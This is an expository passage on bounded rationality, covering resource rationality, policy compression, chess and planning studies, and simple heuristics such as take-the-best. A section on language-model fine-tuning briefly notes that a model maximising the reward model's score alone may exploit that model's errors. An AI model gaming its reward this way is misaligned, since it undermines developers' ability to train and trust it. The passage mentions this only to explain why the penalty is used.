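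The seller may not need to do any algebra to decide when to stop searching. Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, childhood development and experience have mostly solved the optimisation problem for people, leaving them with a simple rule. They contrast this with the economist George Stigler's 1961 analysis, which treated the search for low prices as a problem that shoppers had to solve themselves. Gerd Gigerenzer, the leading advocate of simple heuristics, rejects both versions of optimisation under constraints.

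Lieder and Griffiths are not consistent about whether resource rationality is a theory of how people ought to think. They write that bounded optimality, with reasonable assumptions about the mind, gives a realistic normative standard. But they also call resource rationality a methodological device for building models rather than a new standard for assessing people's judgements. The difference matters because a modeller can drop the assumption of optimality when it doesn't fit the data.

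### How people plan

If thinking is a decision with costs and benefits, people should think more when it is more useful. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this with 12.49 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they compared the move the chess program Stockfish chose after searching one step ahead with the move it chose after searching 15 steps ahead. They defined the benefit of computation as how much the second move improved the probability of winning over the first, as estimated by the deeper search. The benefit was zero when the two moves were the same.

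Players took longer over moves with a higher benefit under all 11 time limits. When each player had 60 seconds for the whole game, they spent 0.67 seconds longer on moves with a benefit of 0.4 than on moves with a benefit of 0. With 600 seconds each, the difference was 6.7 seconds. Stronger players adjusted their time more closely to the benefit, although Russek and colleagues call this difference modest.

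Players can't know the benefit before thinking, so the researchers also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and a deeper search might change their order. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. It even predicted thinking time in positions where the deeper search confirmed the original choice. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the agent is right to examine the second move even though half the time it will turn out to be worth 4.

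The researchers do not claim that players calculate any of this. Someone who slows down when two moves look close would produce much the same pattern. The results are good evidence that players think longer when thinking is more valuable, but weaker evidence that they think for the right amount of time.

Other experiments examine which possibilities people consider. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked volunteers to plan a route through six states, each with two exits that led to gains or losses. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes the task as requiring two to eight moves per trial, giving 4 to 256 possible routes. The volunteers stopped evaluating a route as soon as they came to a large loss.

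This habit saves a great deal of effort, since ruling out one of the two first moves in an eight-move problem removes 128 of the 256 routes. But a route that loses 70 and then gains 140 is better than one that gains 20 twice, and a person who stops at the loss will never find it. Huys and colleagues report that volunteers kept pruning even when it was overwhelmingly counterproductive, and that an ordinary dislike of losses did not explain it. They call the habit Pavlovian, meaning that a large loss triggers it as a reflex. The habit might still belong to a good general program if routes that begin with heavy losses seldom turn out well in everyday life. The experiment tested only one environment, so it does not settle whether this is the case.

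In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022), Frederick Callaway and colleagues asked participants to choose a route whose rewards were hidden, and charged them a fee for each click to reveal one. The fee represented the effort of planning, and the clicks recorded which possibilities participants considered, in what order and when they stopped. The researchers derived the optimal planning strategy and compared it with simpler rules, such as always following up the route that looks best so far. Such rules were nearly optimal in some environments and poor in others. People changed their strategies to suit the environment, and the optimal model described their behavior better overall than any single rule did. However, they also departed from it in systematic ways that the researchers could not fully explain.

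People also adjust how far ahead they look. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) reports that people's initial planning depth matched the minimum that each problem required, from one step to eight. Practice also affects planning depth. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a model of tree search to people's moves in four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. Stronger players searched deeper, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on mobile phones. In a later model based on these data, from *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, practised players search about five moves deep. People new to a game seem to rely on quick, shallow simulation instead.

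Planning can also take less computation if a person first chooses a subgoal, such as getting to the station before thinking about trains. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* proposes that people pick subgoals that reduce the work of planning without making the route much worse. In a large experiment, this account predicted people's subgoal choices well.

### How reasoning models use computation

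Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) they write is a rough measure of how much computation they do. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared this number with the time people spent on the same problems. The models wrote more tokens on the problems and kinds of task that took people longer.

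But models also use computation where it has little value. Xingyu Chen and colleagues found in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2025) that models often produced several solutions to very easy problems after the first was already correct. Training helps to explain this. If the reward depends only on the final answer, extra tokens don't reduce it, so the model has no incentive to stop. A developer can change this by subtracting a small penalty for each token, and the size of the penalty then determines how much thinking is rational. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, for example, a 1,000-token check that raises the chance of being right by half a percentage point is worth making only if the total penalty for those tokens is less than 0.005.

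*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models given puzzles of adjustable difficulty wrote more as the puzzles became harder, but then wrote less as their accuracy collapsed, even though they had tokens left. The researchers treated this as a limit on the models' reasoning. Critics replied that some of the largest puzzles had no solution and that others required answers too long for the models to write out. Thinking less on the hardest puzzles can be rational, because computation that cannot lead to a better answer has no benefit. It would be a mistake only if more thinking would have raised the models' chance of success enough to justify the extra computation.

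### Is the best heuristic any easier to find?

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has long argued that psychologists should not explain behaviour by computations that no brain could finish in a reasonable time. She and her colleagues apply the same argument to resource rationality. Searching through every possible heuristic may be at least as hard as solving the problem the heuristic was meant to simplify.

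How hard it is to find the best program for an agent depends on the class of programs considered. For the mail sorter, there are about a trillion ways to select from 40 networks, even if the selected networks always run from quickest to slowest. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best selection in about 1.3 million steps, a number proportional to the square of the number of networks times their total running time. They expected strict bounded optimality to be much harder to achieve for richer classes of programs. Das argues that the design problem is typically intractable, so bounded optimality only moves the burden from the agent to its designer.

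Moving the burden of computation to a designer, or to evolution, is still useful, because a great deal of computation can go into finding one program that then makes millions of decisions. If finding a better program takes a million units and the program gains 2 units on each decision, the gains make up for the search after 500,000 decisions.

This answers the complaint about the resources that computation uses, but not the complaint about intractability. In *How intractability spans the cognitive and evolutionary levels of explanation* (2020), Patricia Rich, van Rooij and colleagues argue that evolution and learning also have limited time, so a problem that is intractable for a brain is also intractable for natural selection. Lieder and Griffiths concede part of this, since they do not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. A good approximation may be enough, although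 Liu's theorems show that approximation can be intractable too. Those theorems cover every possible signal process, but the environments people evolved in may be much easier.

The objection is therefore strong against the claim that human minds actually are optimal for their resources. It is weaker against bounded optimality as a standard, because some program the machine can run is the best one whether or not anyone can find it. For practical work, Das recommends using the best program known so far and testing it on problems that are as realistic as possible. He adds that an agent with many tasks may have to use a method that takes little computation for each, and so may look irrational to an observer who studies only one task.

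### Can any behaviour count as optimal?

Resource rationality also gives researchers a lot of freedom. An agent that takes the known move worth 10 without checking the other is rational if thinking costs more than 2, and an agent that checks is rational if thinking costs less than 2. If researchers can choose the cost after seeing what the agent did, either action will fit the theory. This is a real danger in the procedure that Lieder and Griffiths recommend, which is to derive the best strategy from an assumed set of mental operations and costs, compare it with people's behaviour, and revise the assumptions if the two disagree.

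Lieder and Griffiths say a model may include a penalty for the effort of overriding an automatic response. If overriding the urge to stop at a large loss takes enough effort, the volunteers who pruned in Huys's experiment were behaving optimally after all. That explanation means very little unless someone measures the effort in a different task and finds that it is large enough to account for the pruning.

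The best way to make the theory testable is to fix the costs of computation independently of the behavior it is meant to explain. Callaway and colleagues charged a known fee for each click, and Russek and colleagues measured how much a second on the clock was worth to chess players. Lieder and Griffiths cite an experiment in which the theory failed such a test. People judged which way most of a set of moving dots were going. They earned points for correct answers, and thinking longer about one display left less time for the others. They gathered more evidence before answering than they should have to earn the most points per second.

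Lieder and Griffiths also allow a researcher to conclude that people still fall well short of the optimal strategy, provided the researcher has made a reasonable attempt to model people's limits from the available evidence. The remaining shortfall can then count as irrational. This conclusion is more convincing when the researcher has measured the limits well. Mental effort is harder to measure than seconds or clicks, so some researchers express it in bits of information.

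## Limits on information and memory

An agent that already had the optimal policy might still be unable to follow it. Storing a one-byte move for each of the 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions in the four-in-a-row game would take about 12,000 terabytes, and a player would also have to tell all those positions apart. A policy, as formally defined, can respond differently to every state, but a brain or a small neural network has to treat many states alike. Researchers can use information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, to measure how finely a policy distinguishes between states.

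### The price of leaving a default

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, start with an agent that has a default policy q, the probabilities with which it would choose each action before any deliberation. Deliberation changes these probabilities to p, at a cost. The agent maximises

F(p) = Σ p(x)·U(x) − (1/β) · Σ p(x)·log[p(x)/q(x)]

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's new probability to its default probability, averaged using the new probabilities. The divergence is zero if the agent keeps its default, and it grows as the agent concentrates on actions that the default made unlikely. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if the logarithm is to base 2, with 1 nat equal to about 1.44 bits. Each nat subtracts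 1/β units of utility from the expected utility, so the penalty for using information is small when β is high.

The logarithm comes from a model of random search. If one option in eight is suitable, an agent that draws options at random needs eight draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require their measure of search effort to depend only on the proportion of suitable options, to rise as that proportion shrinks, and to add up when the agent narrows the options in stages. Narrowing the options to one eighth in one step must then take the same effort as halving them three times. Only a logarithm has these properties, and here it gives 3 bits.

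The best policy for such an agent is

p⋆(x) = q(x)·exp(β·U(x)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent takes its default and multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's utility. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for U(x) and substituting the result into the objective gives

F(p) = (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(p, p⋆)

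The first term does not depend on p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = p⋆, so the agent does best by choosing p⋆. If the default gives every action the same probability, p⋆ is the softmax rule.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions worth 1 and 0, and its default is to pick each half the time.

| β | Chooses the better action | Information cost | Utility minus cost | Utility minus cost if it always chose the better action |
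|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 nats | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.50 nats | 0.79 | 0.77 |

At β = 1, an agent that always chose the better action would incur an information penalty of 0.69 nats and end up with less than the 0.5 it gets by default. The penalty rises faster as the choice becomes more certain. Raising the probability of the better action from 50 to 73 per cent adds 0.11 nats, and raising it from 73 to 100 per cent adds another 0.58. Some wrong choices are therefore optimal under this penalty, though an observer might put them down to carelessness. A random mixture can beat always choosing the best action here because the penalty depends on the probabilities themselves.

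The default matters as much as β. If the default picked the better action only 10 per cent of the time, the agent would choose that action 23 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 69 per cent at β = 3. The agent would never choose an action that had zero probability under its default, whatever the value of β.

An agent can produce these probabilities without calculating them. It draws an action from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β·(U(x) − U_max)), where U_max is the utility of the best action. Otherwise, it draws again. In the example with an even default, the agent always accepts the better action, and it accepts the worse one 37 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 5 per cent at β = 3. It needs fewer than two draws on average at either value of β. The average would be the same with two million actions, half worth 1 and half worth 0, because only the proportion of good options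 matters. Ortega and colleagues regard this as a form of satisficing in which the standard of acceptability is partly random. However, the agent has to know U_max before it starts, and the model assumes that it can evaluate any option in a fixed number of steps.

### Policy compression

So far the default has been given in advance. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, use a version of the theory in which the default is the agent's own record: how often it takes each action across all states. The average divergence between what the agent does in each state and this default is the mutual information between states and actions:

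I(S;A) = Σ P(s) · Σ π(a|s)·log[π(a|s)/P(a)]

Lai and Gershman call this quantity policy complexity. It measures how much one can infer about the agent's action from the state. It is zero when the agent acts the same way in every state and highest when each state has its own action. An agent with limited capacity maximises its reward while keeping policy complexity within that capacity. The solution has the same form as before, with P(a) as the default.

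Suppose a receptionist gets two calls for the sales department for every call about repairs, and each correct transfer is worth 1. Getting every transfer right takes 0.92 bits of information per call, while sending every call to sales takes no information and is right two thirds of the time.

| β | Sales calls transferred correctly | Repair calls transferred correctly | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
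| 0.69 or less | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| 1 | 94% | 31% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 95% |

If the penalty on information is high enough, the receptionist should ignore what callers say. At β = 1 she should listen a little, and most of her mistakes should be repair calls sent to sales. A softmax rule with an even default and the same β would also get 73 per cent of transfers right, but it would spread its errors evenly over both kinds of call and use 0.14 bits per call, compared with 0.08 for the compressed policy. The compressed policy uses less information because it favours sales, the more common kind of call.

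The theory therefore predicts that people with limited capacity will repeat their most common actions, even where those actions are wrong, and will choose partly at random. It also predicts that complex policies take longer to carry out. *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) explains the delay by assuming that memory stores each state as a string of binary digits. If people read the digits at a constant rate, their response time should increase linearly with the complexity of the policy.

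### Tests with people

Lai and Gershman asked 200 people online to learn which of three keys to press for each of three images. Participants usually had 2 seconds to respond and earned more money the more often they were correct.

In the first task, each image had its own best key, and in one condition one image appeared 60 per cent of the time. When participants made mistakes on the other two images, they tended to press the key that was best for the common image, although the remaining key was no worse. The effect was small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two images, and did not appear when all three images were equally common.

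In one condition of the second task, one key was correct for every image, and two of the images also had a second correct key. Participants preferred the shared key on those two images by about a third of a standard deviation. Pressing it every time would have earned as much as any other policy without using any information about the images. The preference is in the direction the theory predicts, but a participant who had fully compressed their policy would have pressed only the shared key. Participants had to discover that key by trial and error, which may partly explain why they also pressed others.

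The third task halved the time limit to 1 second. Policies became less complex, choices became more random and rewards fell. Participants also made more errors with the key that was best for two of the three images, but no more errors with the less common key. This supports compression more strongly than a general loss of accuracy would, because haste alone should increase both kinds of error.

Lai and Gershman compared the theory with a standard softmax learner and with a model that combines reinforcement learning and working memory. Neither alternative predicted the preference for common keys. But a habit of repeating recent movements might also produce this preference, and they acknowledge that other kinds of repetition may have contributed.

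Participants with more complex policies took longer to respond, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.67 across the tasks. This could simply mean that careful people are both slower and more accurate. Liu and colleagues ran a better test by varying the wait between trials. Suppose a quick response takes half a second and is right 70 per cent of the time, while a slow one takes a second and is always right. With no wait, quick responses earn 1.4 rewards per second and slow ones earn 1. With a 2-second wait after each response, slow responses earn more, at 0.33 per second compared with 0.28 for quick ones. In an experiment with 198 people, participants used more complex policies, responded more slowly and repeated the most common key less often when the waits were longer. The wait does not change which key is correct or how long people may take, so these results are good evidence that people adjust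 the complexity of their policies to the reward it brings.

In a second experiment, with 99 people, complexity and response times both rose as the number of images increased from two to four to six. A standard model in which evidence for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold could reproduce the rise in complexity, but not the way response times grew.

People do not always find a good compromise. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) gave 75 participants a larger set of keys, including a safe one that earned an average of 0.2 regardless of the image. With longer deadlines, participants used more complex policies and more of the keys, and they earned more. But 13 participants earned less than they would have by pressing the safe key every time. A limit on information cannot explain their lower earnings, since the safe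 policy requires no information about the images. Liu and Gershman suggest that these participants had learned inaccurate values for the keys, and their simulations with noisy values produced similar losses.

Most of the experiments involve one choice at a time. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, September 2026) extends the theory to tasks with many steps. The learner receives a penalty whenever it takes an action that is more likely in the current state than overall. Wu and Sims tested it in Cliff Walking and in Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, and defined the reaction time in each state as a fixed delay plus the divergence from the default policy. With a heavier penalty, predicted reaction times fell in most places but stayed long near the holes and along the path above the cliff, where a wrong step can lead to a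 fall.

Those times follow from the definition, and Wu and Sims write that the model is "not fit to human data". Its prediction that people will slow down in the same places still needs to be tested. Wu and Sims also moved the hazards after every 100 episodes. Learners with a heavier penalty lost less reward right after each move but earned less by the end of each block.

### Whether bits measure mental effort

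The number of bits in a policy is a poor guide to how hard it is to work out the right action. The quiz about 600-digit products has four possible answers, so a perfect policy uses at most 2 bits per question. Matching four equally common pictures to four keys also takes 2 bits. A child can learn to match the pictures, but nobody has a practical method for the quiz. Lai and Gershman distinguish policy complexity from the number of operations needed to compute an action and from the amount of data needed to learn the policy.

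Even simple responses that take the same number of bits can require different amounts of effort. Pressing the left key for a light on the left and the right key for a light on the right takes one bit. The opposite rule also takes one bit, but people are slower and less accurate with it. In the search model, bits are a poor measure of effort for an agent that actually draws one option after another, because they grow only with the logarithm of the number of draws. If one option in a thousand is suitable, a random search takes 1,000 draws, which corresponds to about 10 bits. If one in a million is suitable, the search takes a thousand times as many draws but only twice as many bits.

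Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, object that KL divergence ignores how similar actions are. If someone's default is always to give 20 tokens to a common fund, every other amount has a default probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite whether she switches to 21 tokens or to none. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, so it is 1 for the first change and 20 for the second. Evans and colleagues propose using this distance as the penalty instead of the divergence.

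Evans and colleagues illustrate the proposal with data from an earlier experiment in which groups of four people played 20 rounds of such a game. Each player had 40 tokens and got back 0.4 for every token they contributed, so players earned the most by contributing nothing. From round to round, most players changed their expected contribution by fewer than 5 tokens, and increases were about as common as decreases. These small changes are weak evidence that people avoid moving far from a habit, because Evans and colleagues compared the measures using policies inferred from each player's average past contributions, and an average over many rounds changes slowly whatever the player does. They did not fit a model of choice to the data, so it is still unclear whether the Wasserstein distance predicts people's decisions better. It has a clear advantage for amounts of money or steering angles, where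 some actions are close together, but little advantage for a choice between unrelated keys.

### Who sets β

Ortega and colleagues assume that a single number, β, can represent every limit on an agent. In policy compression, the agent's capacity and the task together determine β, and 1/β is the extra reward the agent would gain from one more unit of information. Researchers usually estimate β from the choices they want to explain. For example, *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, a study of mice that turned a wheel to report where a pattern had appeared, treats β as a free parameter. *A resource-rational theory of set size effects in human visual working memory* similarly objects that models of memory that assume a fixed capacity, or fit a new one for each number of items, don't explain why a rational agent would have that capacity.

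An observer cannot separate β from the agent's goals using choices alone, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and utility. An agent that picks the better of two actions 73 per cent of the time may have a β of 1 and a utility difference of 1 between the actions, or a β of 3 and a difference of one third. Anyone who tries to infer goals from noisy choices faces the same ambiguity.

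The evidence that β reflects a stable limit is mixed. Lai and Gershman's participants used policies of about the same average complexity in the ordinary condition of all three tasks, and people with more complex policies in one task tended to have more complex policies in the others, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.57. This is more consistency than we would expect if β were freely adjustable. However, the complexity of their policies may have reflected how much effort participants were willing to make rather than how much they could make. Complexity also changed under time pressure and with longer waits, so it is at least partly flexible.

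### Whether good fits show that people optimise

A model in which people balance reward against information can fit their choices closely even if they are doing no such thing. If a person misjudges the value of each action by a random amount and then picks the one that seems best, a suitable distribution of errors gives exactly the softmax probabilities. The 73 per cent in the example could therefore come from an optimal compromise between reward and information or from random errors in judging value.

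If the default can be chosen freely, the theory can fit even more behaviour. An agent that chooses the better action 95 per cent of the time might have a β of 3 and a default that favours neither action, or a β of 1 and a default that picks the better action 88 per cent of the time. Policy compression is easier to test because the default must match how often the agent takes each action overall, and its prediction of a preference for common keys could have turned out wrong.

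Lai and Gershman found that most participants fell short of the best reward available at their level of policy complexity. They also could not determine which version of the compression model was correct, because several fitted the data about equally well. The experiments support the claim that people use less information when it brings little extra reward, but give weaker support to the claim that people reach the best possible compromise between reward and complexity.

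Ortega and colleagues argue that an agent does not have to make this calculation. To avoid the regress of deciding how long to decide, they describe an agent that tries to maximise utility until something interrupts it at an unpredictable moment. An observer can then describe the result as the best trade-off between utility and cost, although the agent never considered the cost. On this account, even if the trade-off fitted the agent's behaviour perfectly, that would not show that the agent had calculated it.

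### The same penalty in language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model by training a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, and then training the language model to earn high scores from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the expected score minus a penalty for KL divergence from a reference model, often the language model before this stage. The optimal policy is again the default, here the reference model, reweighted by the exponential of reward. The developer's coefficient multiplies the penalty, so it corresponds to 1/β. If one response scores a point more than another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by 2.7 when the coefficient is 1, and by about 22,000 when it is 0.1.

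Developers use the penalty mainly because the reward may be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a model that maximises the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the language model's responses close to the kinds the reward model was trained on, where the language is also known to be of reasonable quality. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that training without the penalty risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities it had before. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the formula another interpretation, in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

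None of these reasons concerns a limit on what the language model can store or process. Generating a word takes the same amount of computation however far the model has moved from its starting policy. The developer chooses the penalty's coefficient and can set it to zero, whereas a person with a limited memory can't choose to remove that limit. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several studies that report better performance without the penalty.

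## Simple rules suited to their environment

In resource rationality and policy compression, an agent uses a simple rule as a compromise, giving up some reward to save time, effort or memory. Psychologists who study ecological rationality make the stronger claim that a simple rule suited to its environment can do better than a complicated one, even when thinking takes no time, effort or memory.

The idea goes back to Simon, who compared rational behaviour to scissors whose two blades are the structure of the environment and the computing power of the actor. Explaining the behaviour requires looking at both. In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), he described an organism whose only need is food. It wanders at random until it sees some, then walks over and eats. It has no utility function and never works out the best route.

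Suppose each move brings 1,000 new places into view, and one place in 10,000 holds food. If the organism sees three moves ahead and can go 100 moves without eating, it must spot food within 97 moves. The chance that a single move reveals no food is about 0.905, so the chance of starving before the next meal is 0.905⁹⁷, or about 6 in 100,000. If food were half as common, the risk under the same rule would be about 8 in 1,000. Whether wandering is sensible therefore depends on how the food is spread as well as on the organism.

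### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, gave Simon's idea a precise form with a rule called take-the-best, which answers questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The rule uses cues, which are features that tend to go with a large population. A cue's validity is how often the city with the feature is the larger one, among pairs where only one city has the feature.

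Here are three of the nine cues they used, for Cologne and Hannover:

| Cue | Validity | Cologne | Hannover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former exposition site | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| Football team in the top league | 87% | Yes | No |
| State capital | 77% | No | Yes |

A person who uses take-the-best with these cues goes through four steps.

1. She checks whether she has heard of both cities. If she had heard of only one, she would choose it and stop.
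2. She looks up the most valid cue. Both cities are former exposition sites, so this cue does not help.
3. She looks up the next cue. Cologne has a team in the top league and Hannover does not.
4. She chooses Cologne and stops, without asking which city is a state capital.

The answer is right, since Cologne had 953,551 inhabitants in the data and Hannover 513,010. Someone who counted all three cues would have found that each city had two of them, and would have had to guess. But the football cue gives the wrong answer for Essen and Dortmund. Both are former exposition sites and only Dortmund has a team in the top league, yet Essen had about 28,000 more people.

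The rule resembles satisficing, because the search ends at the first cue that is good enough to decide the question. It is also noncompensatory, meaning no number of less valid cues can outweigh the deciding cue.

### Tests against regression

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who recognised from none to all of the cities and knew between 0 and 100 per cent of the facts about them. In a pilot survey of 26 Chicago undergraduates, when a student recognised only one of two cities, that city was the larger one about 80 per cent of the time, so they used the same rate for the simulated people.

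The competitors used every available cue. Tallying counts the cues in a city's favour, and weighted tallying multiplies each by its validity. The two linear models also subtract points for cues against a city. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, chooses the weights that best fit the actual populations and allows for overlap between cues. Minimalist is a variant of take-the-best that looks up cues in random order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the number of cities recognised.

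| Method | 10% of facts known | 50% known | 100% known | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 62.1 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 65.8 |
| Weighted tallying | 62.1 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Multiple regression | 62.5 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 65.7 |
| Tallying | 62.0 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 65.6 |
| Minimalist | 61.9 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Weighted linear model | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Unit-weight linear model | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 62.1 |

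Take-the-best matched regression while looking up an average of 5.9 of 20 possible pieces of information per question. Its lead over the linear models is weaker evidence for the value of using one cue. Most German cities lack most of the nine features, so the linear models often scored a recognised city below an unrecognised one. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these models choose recognised cities over unrecognised ones, as take-the-best does, the gap disappeared.

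The test also measured how well each method fitted cities whose populations had already been used in the calculation. A better test of prediction sets the weights and the order of the cues with some cases, then applies them to others. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein did this in 1999 with 20 data sets on subjects from house prices to homelessness. On the data used for fitting, regression got 77 per cent right and take-the-best 75 per cent. On new cases, regression fell to 68 per cent and take-the-best to 71 per cent, although take-the-best looked up only about a third as many cues.

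A rule that is simple to use may still be hard to find. The psychologists Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson objected that somebody has to put the cues in order before take-the-best can start. For the German cities, checking nine cues on every pair takes 30,627 comparisons. The same point applies to the medical example that Gigerenzer and Todd use to introduce their approach in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*. A doctor must quickly decide whether a heart attack patient is at high risk. Statisticians devised a procedure with at most three yes-or-no questions, and it classified patients more accurately than standard methods with up to 19 variables. The doctor can use the procedure without any calculation, but the statisticians needed a computer and a large set of patient records to devise it.

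### When less knowledge helps

The recognition step can make ignorance useful. Suppose someone has heard of half the cities and knows nothing else about them. In about half of all pairs she recognises exactly one city, and choosing it is right 80 per cent of the time. In the other pairs she guesses, so her overall score is ½ × 80 + ½ × 50 = 65 per cent. If she had heard of every city but knew no other facts, she would guess every time and score 50 per cent.

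The effect shrinks once people know some facts. Suppose a person is right 75 per cent of the time when she recognises both cities. She scores 75 per cent if she has heard of all 83 cities and about 75.8 per cent if she has heard of 71. Her score falls as she learns the last 12 names because she is right more often when she recognises only one city and picks it (80 per cent) than when she recognises both and relies on her facts.

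This calculation assumes, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulation did, that recognition stays 80 per cent reliable however many cities a person knows. The assumption would fail for someone who learned city names at random. There is some evidence from real people, though. American students judged the sizes of German cities slightly more accurately than those of American cities, and German students did slightly better on American cities than on German ones.

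### Why a simpler rule can predict better

A rule makes errors for two reasons. Bias is the error that would remain if one averaged the rule's predictions over many samples, because the rule cannot express the true pattern. Variance is the error that comes from the accidents of the particular sample. For squared errors,

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the part that no rule can predict. A flexible rule has low bias, but it follows every accident in a small sample. A simple rule is more likely to be wrong on average but changes less from one sample to the next.

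Suppose a café has an average of 105 customers on Saturdays and 95 on Sundays, with a standard deviation of 20 on either day. The owner does not know these averages and wants to estimate them. She can average each day separately, which has no bias, or use the average over all the days for both, which has a bias of 5. The table leaves out the noise, which is the same for both methods.

| Weeks of records | Separate averages | One common average |
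|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 25 + 100 = 125 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 + 50 = 75 |
| 8 | 50 | 25 + 25 = 50 |
| 16 | 25 | 25 + 12.5 = 37.5 |

The common average wrongly treats the two days as identical, yet it is more accurate until she has eight weeks of records. This advantage does not come from limited memory or the effort of calculation.

In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton applied this explanation to take-the-best. The rule ignores overlaps between cues when it ranks them. A version that accounted for them fitted known cities more closely but predicted new ones worse when the sample was small. Estimating how every cue relates to every other takes far more data than estimating each cue's validity on its own.

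### When a simple rule loses nothing

A simple rule can lose no accuracy even with unlimited data. Suppose the true value of an option is a weighted sum of yes-or-no cues. If each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights, as with 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best always agrees with the full sum. An option with only the first cue scores 4, and a rival with the other two scores 3. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, the rival scores 5, but take-the-best still chooses the first option.

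An option has simple dominance over another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Anyone who knows which direction is good for each cue can then choose correctly without knowing the cues' weights.

Cumulative dominance covers more cases, but it requires knowing the order of the weights. Suppose one option has the first and third cues and another has the second and third. The running totals are 1, 1 and 2 for the first option and 0, 1 and 2 for the second. Because the first option's total is never lower, its weighted sum is at least as high under any weights that do not increase from the first cue to the last. The computer scientist Özgür Şimşek examined 51 natural data sets in 2013 and found all three conditions common. These results concern agreement with a weighted sum, so they do not guarantee that a simple rule works well when one cue changes the meaning of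 another.

### Short planning horizons

The same trade-off between bias and variance appears when a reinforcement learning agent plans. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two discount factors that most work treats as one. The evaluation factor is part of the problem and determines a policy's return. The agent uses the planning factor to compute a policy from its model. Lowering the planning factor can save computation even with a perfect model, but it can improve the policy only when the model is imperfect, such as one estimated from a few observations.

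In the earlier two-action example, A gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while B gives 0 and leads to a state that gives 2 at every step forever. In a modified version, B reaches the second state only one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. With an evaluation factor of 0.9, always choosing A is then worth 10, and repeating B until it works is worth about 9.5. An agent that has tried B once and reached the second state will believe that B always works. If it plans with a factor of 0.9, it values B at 18 and wrongly chooses it. If it plans with a factor of 0.4, it values A at 1.67 and B at 1.33 and correctly chooses A. In the original version, where B always works, the agent that plans with 0.4 still chooses A, which is worth 8 less than B under the evaluation factor of 0.9.

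Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. If no rewards tie, there is only one such policy at a planning factor of 0, and it takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. As the factor rises, the set of possible optimal policies can grow but never loses members. With 10 states and 2 actions, it eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, as long as the best available reward is not the same in every state. A low planning factor therefore restricts which policies the agent can learn, much as the common average restricts the café owner.

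They also prove an upper limit on the lost return. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

(γ_eval − γ)·R_max / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] · √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

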